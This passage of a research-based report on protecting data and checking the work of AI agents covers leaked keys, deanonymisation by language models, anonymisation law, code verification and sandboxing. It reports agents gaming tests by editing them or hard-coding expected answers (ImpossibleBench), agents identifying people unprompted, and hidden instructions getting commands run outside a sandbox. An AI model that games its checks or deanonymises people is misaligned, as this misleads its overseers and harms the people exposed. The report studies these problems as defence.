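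Some leaks come from the way people connect agents to tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, and 2,117 of them were valid. Popular set-up guides often tell users to put keys directly into these files. Redacting the agent's prompts doesn't protect those keys if the user publishes the file. A redaction tool could also cause such a leak by restoring a real key in code the agent has written. SlotGuard avoids this by supplying the key to the running program instead.

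Leaked secrets can stay dangerous for years. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. A token that works for only one session would have expired long before then.

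## Anonymisation: whether people stay unidentifiable once names are gone

Redaction removes items that someone has decided are sensitive. Anonymisation has to do more, because it fails if anyone can identify people in the data, even by combining details that look harmless. In the invoice example, this matters for suppliers who are sole traders if the firm keeps the invoices or shares them with a university.

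### How ordinary details single someone out

Suppose one of the nameless suppliers is among 30,000 sole traders in a county, and the invoices reveal four more facts about this person. These figures are invented.

| Detail | Share of the remaining group that fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Sole trader in the county | | 30,000 |
| Plumber | 1 in 25 | 1,200 |
| Works from one particular town | 1 in 20 | 60 |
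| Adapts bathrooms for disabled people | 1 in 10 | 6 |
| Did no work in August | 1 in 6 | 1 |

The number of people who fit every detail is N × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄, where N is the starting group and each f is the share of the remaining people who fit the next detail. The plumber's name isn't in this calculation, so removing it gives no protection against someone who can look up the other details. Making the details vaguer does help. If the invoices gave the county instead of the town, about 20 people would fit, but nobody could then use the data to compare prices between towns.

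Researchers knew long before AI agents existed that people can be identified from data without names. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex could single out 87% of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a few film preferences per person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes both findings.

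These methods needed data in neat tables. A skilled investigator took hours to identify someone from ordinary writing, so it was rarely worth trying to identify people who posted under a pseudonym.

### Matching people from their writing

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models remove that protection. They built three datasets in which they knew which records belonged to the same person. The first paired LinkedIn profiles with accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after the researchers removed names and links. The second separated Reddit users' comments about films in a large forum from those in several smaller ones. The third split Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart. In each case, the task was to match a person's record in one part of the dataset to their record in the other.

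Recall is the share of people with a match whom the attacker correctly identifies. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and the attacker may decline to guess. The models achieved up to 68% recall at 90% precision, while the best earlier method had a recall near zero. For 1,000 people with a match, that means 680 correct identifications and about 76 wrong ones. The wrong ones can do harm too, because an innocent person may be blamed for what someone else wrote.

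Recall depended heavily on how much people had revealed. With about 89,000 Hacker News accounts to choose from, the models matched 55% of the LinkedIn profiles at 90% precision. They matched only 8.5% of the film fans, about half of whom had mentioned just one film in both profiles. Among those who had mentioned ten or more in both, the models matched 48%.

The results probably overstate the danger to careful people. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. Every person in the main tests also had a match to find. The researchers estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, recall at 90% precision would fall to about 9%, which is still a lot of people on a large website.

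In a separate test, agents with web access named 226 of 338 Hacker News users correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 each. Lermen and colleagues think the models use the same clues as a good investigator but cost much less. If so, the main change is that more people are worth identifying, because a jealous colleague can now afford a search that once made sense only for the police.

An agent may also identify people when nobody wants it to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked data to individuals during harmless tasks, and did so more often when asked. On the sparsest version of the Netflix problem, their agents identified 79.2% of people, while an older matching method identified 56.0%. A firm that gives an agent nameless invoices and a web browser could therefore end up with the plumber's name in a report.

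### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they use AI at work. From the 125 interviews with scientists, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out 24 that seemed to discuss a published work and used commercially available models to try to find each work. After checking the matches by hand, Li was confident of six.

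The matches were to publications. Some were theses, which identify a single author, but a match to a jointly written paper only narrows the choice to its authors. Li succeeded with 25% of the interviews tried, or about 5% of all the scientists. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had identified nine correctly and two wrongly. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Neither study asked the participants to confirm their identities, so both counts rest on the researchers' judgement.

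The interviews contain things the scientists might not want their colleagues to read. Some criticised collaborators or doubted their own technical skills, and some described uses of AI that an employer or journal might not allow.

Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the release and suggested taking the data down. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified the description of the data but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

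Moving a risk is easier to defend when the people who bear it have consented, but they need to know what they are consenting to. The interviewer told participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, and few people would guess that a 50-cent search might link their answers to them. The redaction could have made things worse if it led participants or readers to think the problem was solved.

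### Rewriting text so that agents can't identify the speaker

Li and two colleagues then worked on a defence in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026). They ran the earlier attack on all 1,250 interviews and kept the 53 for which they could verify a match to a person or a small group. They anonymised these 53 in several ways and had three models with web search try to identify the speakers again.

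Their own method, AURA, works in four steps:

1. A model with web search lists what could identify this particular speaker, in addition to eight standard attributes such as age, occupation and location.
2. Another model rewrites the transcript repeatedly until it can no longer infer those attributes. The software marks every passage that changed.
3. A model writes several possible replacements for the marked passages and leaves the rest of the transcript alone.
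4. The software chooses the version that gives away least about the speaker. If two versions are equally safe, it takes the one that keeps more information.

The table shows how many of the 53 speakers the attackers identified, from the least to the most successful attacker. "Information kept" is the share of 4,758 pairs of facts that a reader could still recover. Each pair links something about a speaker's background to something that speaker said.

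| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which looks for names and similar items | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier language-model anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

Presidio caught every personal detail in the synthetic CVs, but it left about half of these speakers identifiable to two of the attackers and three quarters identifiable to the third. These results don't conflict, because the CV test counts how many items on a set list the software finds. That list doesn't include details like an unusual research project, which can also identify a scientist.

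Most of AURA's privacy advantage seems to come from the first step. When the researchers limited it to the eight standard attributes, attackers identified 3 to 14 speakers, close to the result for the earlier anonymiser. AURA mostly removes information about who the speaker is. Readers could still recover more than 96% of the facts about what people said, so a study of opinions about AI would lose little, although a study of how those opinions differ between professions would lose more.

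The 53 transcripts are a deliberately hard sample, 4.2% of the full set of 1,250 interviews, so the percentages don't apply to interviews in general. If Presidio had processed the full set, the 26 to 40 people it failed to protect would have been 2% to 3% of everyone interviewed, not counting anyone the first attack missed. AURA's failures would have been at most 0.6%, again not counting anyone the first attack missed.

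The sample is also small, so even where an attacker identified nobody, the true rate for transcripts like these could be as high as about 7%. The three attackers may have identified different people, so using all three could identify more people than using any one. The main results don't include a count for these attackers on the original transcripts, so part of the drop from 53 could be due to the attackers rather than the rewriting. The missing count doesn't affect the comparison between methods, in which AURA did best among those that left the text usable.

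### What differential privacy guarantees and what it costs

Li and colleagues acknowledge that AURA comes with no formal guarantee. It withstood three particular models, and a better one might succeed.

Publishing only totals instead of individual records can still expose people. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, give an example. A company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that it has six engineers, and that five of them form a team that costs €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

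Differential privacy protects against this kind of subtraction. It adds random noise to a result so that the result would have been nearly as likely if any one person's data had been left out. Let M be the procedure that produces the published result, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set of possible results S,

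Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε gives strong protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the plumber is in the data. After seeing a result published with ε = 0.1, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 10 it is 99.995%.

The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows and however good future models become. No other method here offers that. Readers can still draw general conclusions from the published figures, though. If they show that plumbers in the county wait 60 days to be paid, a reader may guess that this plumber does too, and could have made the same guess if the plumber had never been in the data.

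This protection makes published figures less accurate. At ε = 0.1, the standard method raises or lowers a count by about 10 on average. That hardly matters for a count of 4,000 suppliers, but it makes a count of six useless. Repeated releases also weaken the protection, because ten results published at ε = 0.1 can together reveal as much as one at ε = 1.

Differential privacy works much less well on text. Li and colleagues tested a method that replaces words at random, with a separate ε for each word. At the strictest setting, ε = 10, no attacker identified anyone, but the transcripts kept 0% of the measured information. At the loosest, ε = 140, attackers identified 4 to 10 speakers and the text kept 59.3%, so AURA did better on both measures. Because a transcript has thousands of words, even ε = 10 per word is a very weak guarantee. The attackers probably failed mainly because the text no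 longer made sense, rather than because of the formal guarantee.

Differential privacy suits a firm that wants to publish average payment times for large groups of suppliers, but it won't produce invoices that an agent can practise on.

### Who carries the remaining risk

Anonymisation usually lowers the total risk, because some attackers fail and others don't try. But it lowers the organisation's risk more than everyone else's. If the data count as anonymous, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, no longer applies to them. The firm can share them more freely, and a leak is less likely to lead to a fine. Any remaining risk of being identified falls on the plumber, who probably doesn't know the data exist and can't use the GDPR to have them deleted.

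The remaining risk also grows with time. A firm can't recall a dataset that others have copied, and later attackers will have better models and more public information to compare it with. Li didn't count one of the interviews as a success because the project it described was apparently still under review. The search had already found papers by a similar group of authors, and the interviewee may become identifiable once the new paper comes out.

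A test on the day of release can't measure the risk from later models. In the study of 53 transcripts, GPT-5.1 identified 26 speakers after Presidio's redaction, while GPT-5.4-mini identified 40 from the same text. A firm that tested only with GPT-5.1 would have underestimated the risk. Newer models have appeared since. Li and colleagues recommend testing with several attackers before a release and telling participants about the remaining risk.

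The firm can sometimes avoid the trade-off by writing fictional invoices to test its next agent. These could have the same awkward features as the real ones, such as credit notes and inconsistent supplier names, without containing details of any real plumber. They might miss oddities that occur only in real invoices, so the firm could run a final test on the originals inside its own systems.

### When EU law treats data as anonymous

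The main recent ruling arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning that codes replaced the names but the SRB could still link the codes to people. Some of those people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data.

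The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the September ruling, sets out three findings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, and a regulator doesn't need to analyse its content or effects to establish this.
- Pseudonymised data aren't personal data for everyone in all cases. If the recipient has no realistic way to identify the people, the data may be anonymous for that recipient.
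- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation that collected them, at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The Court sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling interprets the data protection rules for EU institutions, and the EDPB applies the same reasoning to the GDPR. According to its draft guidelines, data are anonymous for an organisation if they don't relate to a person, or if that organisation can't identify the person by any means it is reasonably likely to use. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero. It may be insignificant because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or is against the law, though a promise in a contract doesn't count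 as a legal ban.

The EDPB proposes three tests for whether data are anonymous. No record should have a unique combination of details, nobody should be able to link a record to the same person's record elsewhere, and nobody should be able to infer something specific about a person from the data. Data that pass all three tests are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis.

The plumber's record fails the first test because only one person fits it. What follows depends on who holds the invoices:

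- The firm still has the originals and can identify the plumber, so its duties don't change.
- If an AI provider processes the invoices on the firm's behalf, the firm's position counts for both of them. Replacing names with placeholders before calling the model reduces what a leak can reveal, but the data remain personal data in the provider's hands.
- If a university receives the invoices for its own research, its own means of identification count. These include hiring someone else to do the work. They also include cheap AI agents, which the EDPB expects to reduce the time and cost of identification further.

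According to the EDPB, anonymous data can also become personal again if better technology makes identification realistic, and whoever controls the data is then answerable for how they use it. This gives organisations a reason to repeat their checks, but it does little to protect the plumber if people who ignore the law already have copies.

The guidelines are still a draft, which the EDPB adopted in July 2026 and opened for consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The law may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, under which data that could identify someone would not always be personal. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states rejected this in October 2026. They want to keep the existing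 definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament still had to settle its position before the three institutions could negotiate, so for now the existing definition applies, as the Court interpreted it.

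## Code verification: what tests, review and proofs establish about an agent's code

Redaction and anonymisation can keep supplier details from people who shouldn't see them, but they don't make the totals in the auditor's email correct. The agent wrote the script that calculates those totals, and the firm can check that script in four ways.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
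|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The script, sample invoices and the expected totals | The script gives the expected totals on those samples | All other invoices, and mistakes in the expected totals |
| Security scan | The script, plus a list of dangerous patterns or a stream of odd inputs | No listed pattern appears, or no input caused a crash | Faults that match no pattern and crash nothing |
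| Review by a person or model | The script and a description of the task | The reviewer found no problem | Whatever the reviewer overlooked or misunderstood |
| Formal proof | The script, a mathematical specification and a model of how the computer behaves | The script meets the specification on every input the specification allows | Mistakes in the specification, the model or the software that checks the proof |

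Passing tests establishes that the script gives an acceptable answer for the sets of invoices tested. A proof establishes this for every set of invoices the specification allows. Both depend on how the specification defines an acceptable answer, so if that definition is badly written, a harmful script can pass the tests or be proved correct.

### A correct function with the wrong total

Suppose the specification says that a supplier's total must equal its invoices minus its credit notes, and the agent writes this:

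```
def supplier_total(invoices, credit_notes):
    return sum(invoices) - sum(credit_notes)
```

The function meets its specification, but if a supplier emails the same £800 invoice twice and both copies are saved in the folder, it reports £1,600. Tests on folders without duplicates won't reveal the mistake. A proof does cover folders with duplicates, but it only guarantees that the function will count both copies. If the firm adds "count each invoice number once" to the specification, the proof fails, which reveals the fault.

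Verification can miss harm to the suppliers in the same way. If the specification mentions only totals, a script that writes the right totals meets it, even if the script also copies account numbers into the output file.

Testing more samples is a slow way to find such a fault. If the script gives a wrong total for a share q of folders, n randomly chosen folders will all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, even if the tester knows every right answer. If one quarterly folder in 100 contains a duplicate, 20 folders will all pass 82% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 300 folders, or 75 years of invoices. A tester who thinks of duplicates can write a test for them in a minute.

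This has happened with proved code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents writing security software in a language designed for proofs. One routine, for an encryption method called FrodoKEM, packed messages in a way that worked only for the method's smallest version. Every proof succeeded, and the smallest version passed its tests. The researchers found the fault only when they ran the larger versions and compared the output with known correct answers.

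Proof can also expose a fault that everyday use would miss. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a cryptographic routine that returned a few wrong bytes if a program collected its output in several uneven pieces, but not if the program collected it all at once. The researchers found the bug while trying to prove the routine correct. The software's developers found it independently by differential testing, which runs two versions of a program and compares the results, so a good test was enough to catch it.

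### Code that passes its tests and still isn't good enough

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, measured how often a project's maintainers would accept AI code that had passed its tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed, and 47 patches by people that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

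The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR measured the models against that figure instead of 100%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests weren't good enough to accept. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests.

The rejections don't measure harm, because maintainers could reject a patch for being untidy as well as for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem, and untidy code may never hurt anyone. Maintainers also rejected a third of the human patches, which suggests that some rejections were a matter of taste. The models had one attempt each, whereas a person would normally get comments and revise the patch. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share rejected is probably different today. In June 2026, the AI company Cognition published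 a newer benchmark, FrontierCode, which grades patches against criteria written by the projects' maintainers (AI Beat, 2026).

In a more recent study, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six publicly known security flaws, varying the instructions and whether the model got feedback from a validator. A patch counted as successful if it closed every known route of attack and didn't wrongly change anything else. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a fragile check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

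The researchers, from the password-manager company 1Password, picked severe and complicated flaws, so routine fixes probably go better. But a half-fixed flaw can be more dangerous than an unfixed one, because once the tests pass, the maintainer marks it as fixed and stops looking, and users who had been avoiding the affected feature start using it again.

### Agents that aim at the tests

An agent that can see its tests may try to pass them instead of doing the task properly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the specification implied 2. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by disobeying.

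GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of another set, in which the tests also contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of one set of short, single-file problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, which is harder to notice because the tests are unchanged.

These figures describe what models from 2025 did when no honest solution could pass the tests. In ordinary work an honest solution usually exists, so agents should cheat much less often. But real projects contain some outdated or mistaken tests, and an agent that encounters one may change correct code to pass it.

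Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, possible problems.
- Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them. It didn't stop agents from writing code that recognised the tests.
- Letting the agent flag a faulty task for a person and stop cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.
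- Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on a set of short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger ones.

Hiding or locking the tests doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The clerk can do something similar without programming. If they have already worked out the previous quarter's totals by hand, they can keep those figures from the agent, run the finished script on that quarter's invoices and compare the results with their own.

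### What scanners and reviewers notice

A scanner would probably not flag the function that counts invoices twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

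Scanners work better when they are built for the specific system they check. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to audit Miden, a system with its own programming language and almost no developer tools. Over six months, the firm's agents built several tools, including one that analyses Miden code without running it and a mathematical model of how the system executes programs. These tools found real security flaws. One was a missing check that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal account holders' money.

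Human reviewers can miss faults even when they try to find them, as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did. Models reviewing code can miss problems too. When Zhong and colleagues had models look for cheating in the agents' work, the models detected 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but 42% to 65% on the larger ones, which are closer to the jobs that firms give to coding agents.

Category Labs, which is proving that parts of the software behind its Monad blockchain are correct, reports that a proof about one component's code exposed a fault that ordinary review by Claude had missed. This is one company's account of its own work, so it doesn't show how often proofs catch faults that review misses.

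### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proof took so much expert labour that it was impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. The proofs came about like this:

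1. Software converted an existing fuzz test into a specification. The compiled program had to finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, whatever data it received.
2. Claude wrote a proof for Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. If the library had a bug that made the specification false, Claude patched the bug first.
3. Rocq's kernel, the part that does the checking, accepted or rejected the proof.

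According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data to a library. They hold for every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of these bugs, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it.

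The proofs leave out several things that matter to someone using these libraries:

- A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. One that misread every amount on an invoice could pass.
- Functions that the fuzz tests never reach may contain any kind of bug.
- The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a modelled Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. Most office computers use other processors, which run different compiled code.
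- Where Claude patched a library, the proof applies to the patched version, and users of the old version are no safer.

The 123 libraries also include only the targets Anthropic could prove. It is publishing the specifications of those it couldn't, and has invited others to check its work.

Anthropic contrasts the project with seL4, an operating system kernel (the core that controls the hardware) whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison gives a fair idea of how much less work proofs now take, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team showed that its kernel does everything its specification says, which is a much stronger claim than that it never crashes.

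*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof, written with AI agents, about the kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system, and programs running on it. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 per line of kernel code. Nobody has to read the proof, because the proof assistant Rocq checks it. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it.

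Proof finds fewer bugs in code that has already been well tested. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in the standard library of Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The verification did find wrong results from one set of operations, along with missing or incorrect safety notes. The researchers consider the guarantee itself the main benefit, and credit Rust's existing tests with having caught the dangerous bugs earlier. The proofs could therefore reduce expected harm only slightly.

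### Bugs in proved software

In April 2026, a programmer tested lean-zip, a program that compresses and unpacks files, by attacking it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the result. Ten agents had written lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original.

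That theorem alone is weaker than it seems. Two functions that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would send a file made some other way.

The programmer removed the proofs and documentation, so that the attacking agent wouldn't know the code had been proved, and set Claude to work on it. In about 19 hours, it ran more than 105 million fuzz tests. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. But it found two bugs outside the proofs:

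- Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, had a buffer overflow. The proofs assumed that the runtime worked correctly. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released until then.
- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files crashed on a malformed archive. Nobody had proved anything about that part.

Memory errors have caused security holes in compression software for decades, so the clean result for the proved code is impressive. But it doesn't protect users from an attacker who gets in through the runtime. A bug in the runtime is also more serious than one in lean-zip, because it affects unrelated programs.

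The model of the hardware can also be wrong. The xv6 researchers found a bug in the standard RISC-V processor description that their proof relied on. If they had missed it, Rocq could have accepted a valid proof about a processor that behaves differently from the real one. Category Labs describes a similar gap. Its proof about one feature's design could catch mistakes in the design but could miss places where the program departed from it.

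Testing can check some of these assumptions. As part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of how Python behaves. According to OpenNET, the project then checked whether the description matched Python's actual behaviour by running 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and standard Python. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the 850 or so differences were edge cases that the developers already knew about.

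Because of such gaps, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they proved and what they assumed. Anyone can reproduce a reported bug, but trusting a proof requires trusting the definitions, the model and the checker.

### What people still have to check

When agents write the proofs, people's work shifts to the specification. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), agents built proofs about a file-decompression library over 1,595 sessions, but the researchers kept control of the specifications. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for a processor design. Agents could freely change intermediate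 steps in the proof but needed approval to change the specification, and the researchers read roughly 500 lines of definitions themselves.

Experts can save effort by checking the formal statements instead of every step of the proof. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct reports spending most of its human effort checking that the formal statements meant what it intended. This can require reading a thousand lines for a full cryptographic protocol, but Succinct still found it much easier than checking every argument in the original paper. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification and so benefits from that view, but the research projects support the same conclusion.

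A proof is less useful to the finance clerk, who can't read a mathematical specification. Signing off a specification unread gives no more protection than approving prompts unread. The clerk can more easily judge plain examples, such as "two copies of invoice 1047 count once".

Automated checking can also overload the people who fix the faults it finds. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's effort to find security flaws in other people's software with its models. By September 2026, Anthropic had claimed 26,153 findings since April, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Only 2,736 had reached its public ledger, 202 had been fixed and 245 had been withdrawn. Until someone confirms and repairs a flaw, it can do as much damage as before, and finding it has mainly added to somebody's workload, often an unpaid volunteer's.

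### Checks that lower the loss

The evidence suggests that checking an agent's code reduces harm under two conditions. First, the agent must not control the check. Hidden tests and Rocq's kernel meet this condition, but tests that the agent wrote from its own misreading of the task don't. Second, the check must cover the property whose failure would cause the loss. Checking memory safety suits a library that opens files from strangers, because attackers exploit memory errors, but the auditor needs a check that the totals are correct.

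In the invoice example, which uses invented figures, the clerk caught half of the 20 wrong totals, and the other ten cost £4,000. Suppose the firm also compares each run with figures the agent can't see, and this check catches 70% of the wrong totals, leaving six. If the clerk still catches half of those, the loss falls to £1,200. If the clerk relies on the new check and stops looking, the loss is £2,400, still less than before. But if the new check caught less than half of the wrong totals and the clerk stopped looking, the loss would rise above £4,000.

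None of this reduces the £5,000 loss from exposed supplier data. For that, the firm needs to check a different property: that the file for the auditor contains only totals. Software can check the finished file just before the email is sent, without analysing the script that made it.

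## Sandboxed execution: what isolation stops, and how it has failed

Tests and proofs make errors in the agent's invoice script less likely. A sandbox limits the damage if the script is still wrong, or if an attacker has taken control of the agent. It applies the same restrictions to every command, so unlike a clerk or an automated reviewer, it doesn't have to recognise the harmful ones.

### Four layers of isolation

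A sandbox can use one or more of these layers:

- Process limits: the computer's operating system runs the script as usual but refuses some of its requests, such as opening a file outside a chosen folder. The same limits apply to any other program the script starts.
- Container: the script gets its own set of files and can't see other programs, but it still shares the machine's kernel with them. A flaw in the kernel or a careless setting can therefore offer a way out.
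- Virtual machine: the script runs on a simulated computer with its own kernel. To reach the real computer, it has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation.
- Network control: software outside the sandbox decides which connections to let through, often by checking each destination against an allowlist.

File limits and network limits each fail without the other. If the firm confines the agent to the invoice folder but leaves the network open, an agent following an attacker's instructions can't touch payroll, but it can send every invoice to a stranger. If the firm blocks the network but leaves the files open, the agent can't send anything itself, but it may be able to alter a program outside the sandbox that has a connection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* makes the same argument, warning that an agent without file limits could easily escape and get onto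 the network.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox in each of three products.

| | Claude chatbot | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Temporary container on Anthropic's computers | User's computer, under process limits | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Files it can reach | Only those in the session | Can read widely, but writes only in the project folder | Only folders the user shares |
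| What the user has to judge | Nothing | Commands that need an exception | Which folders to share |
| Main drawback | Can't work on the user's own files | Relies on the user's judgement | Slower to start, and hides activity from the firm's security software |

The container mainly protects Anthropic and its other customers, because no code runs on the user's computer. This design is the safest for the user but the least useful for someone who wants an agent to work on an existing project.

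Claude Code's sandbox blocks the network by default but lets the agent read files outside the project. If the user approves a connection to one website, the agent may be able to send that website any file it can read. A program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive hidden instruction or a careless approval can lead that program to run a command without the limits.

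Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge commands. In the original version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, which now runs only the code the agent executes. Anthropic says this change made little difference to security.

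It also moved locally installed tools outside the virtual machine, because they were hard to audit there and some needed to work with other programs on the computer. This change is more significant because the virtual machine no longer limits the damage a faulty or malicious tool can do. Administrators have to decide which tools to trust.

Users can share a folder with Cowork as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. The finance clerk could share the invoices as read-only and provide a second folder for the output. The agent then couldn't damage the originals, though it could still get the total wrong.

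### Fewer prompts and less harm

Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% in internal use, which saves time. People may also pay more attention to the prompts that remain, although experiments on this have had mixed results.

The 84% is the drop in prompts, not in harms such as deleted files or leaked passwords. Removing every prompt would achieve a 100% reduction without making anyone safer. Whether harm falls depends on what happens to the actions that used to trigger a prompt, and on what the software does when the agent tries to leave the sandbox.

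Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions, four that would damage files inside the project folder and six that would reach beyond it. Without a sandbox, the user sees a prompt for each action and stops 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did. With the sandbox, the four actions inside the folder run without a prompt. The other six trigger a request for an exception, and the user, who is less tired, stops 17% of those.

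| Set-up | Harmful actions inside the folder | Harmful actions outside it | Total that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 3.5 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Sandbox, user can grant exceptions | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Sandbox, no exceptions | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Under these assumptions, the sandbox with exceptions reduces the number of prompts but not the number of harmful actions. It could still reduce the loss if damage inside a project is easier to undo, and people may be more suspicious of a request to leave the sandbox than of an ordinary command. The sandbox without exceptions works much better, but it blocks legitimate work that needs something outside it.

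A controlled comparison of losses would settle this. The closest real-world evidence so far is OpenAI's statement about the files GPT-5.6 deleted, but it doesn't show the sandbox's effect separately from Auto-review's.

### How often agents escape from containers

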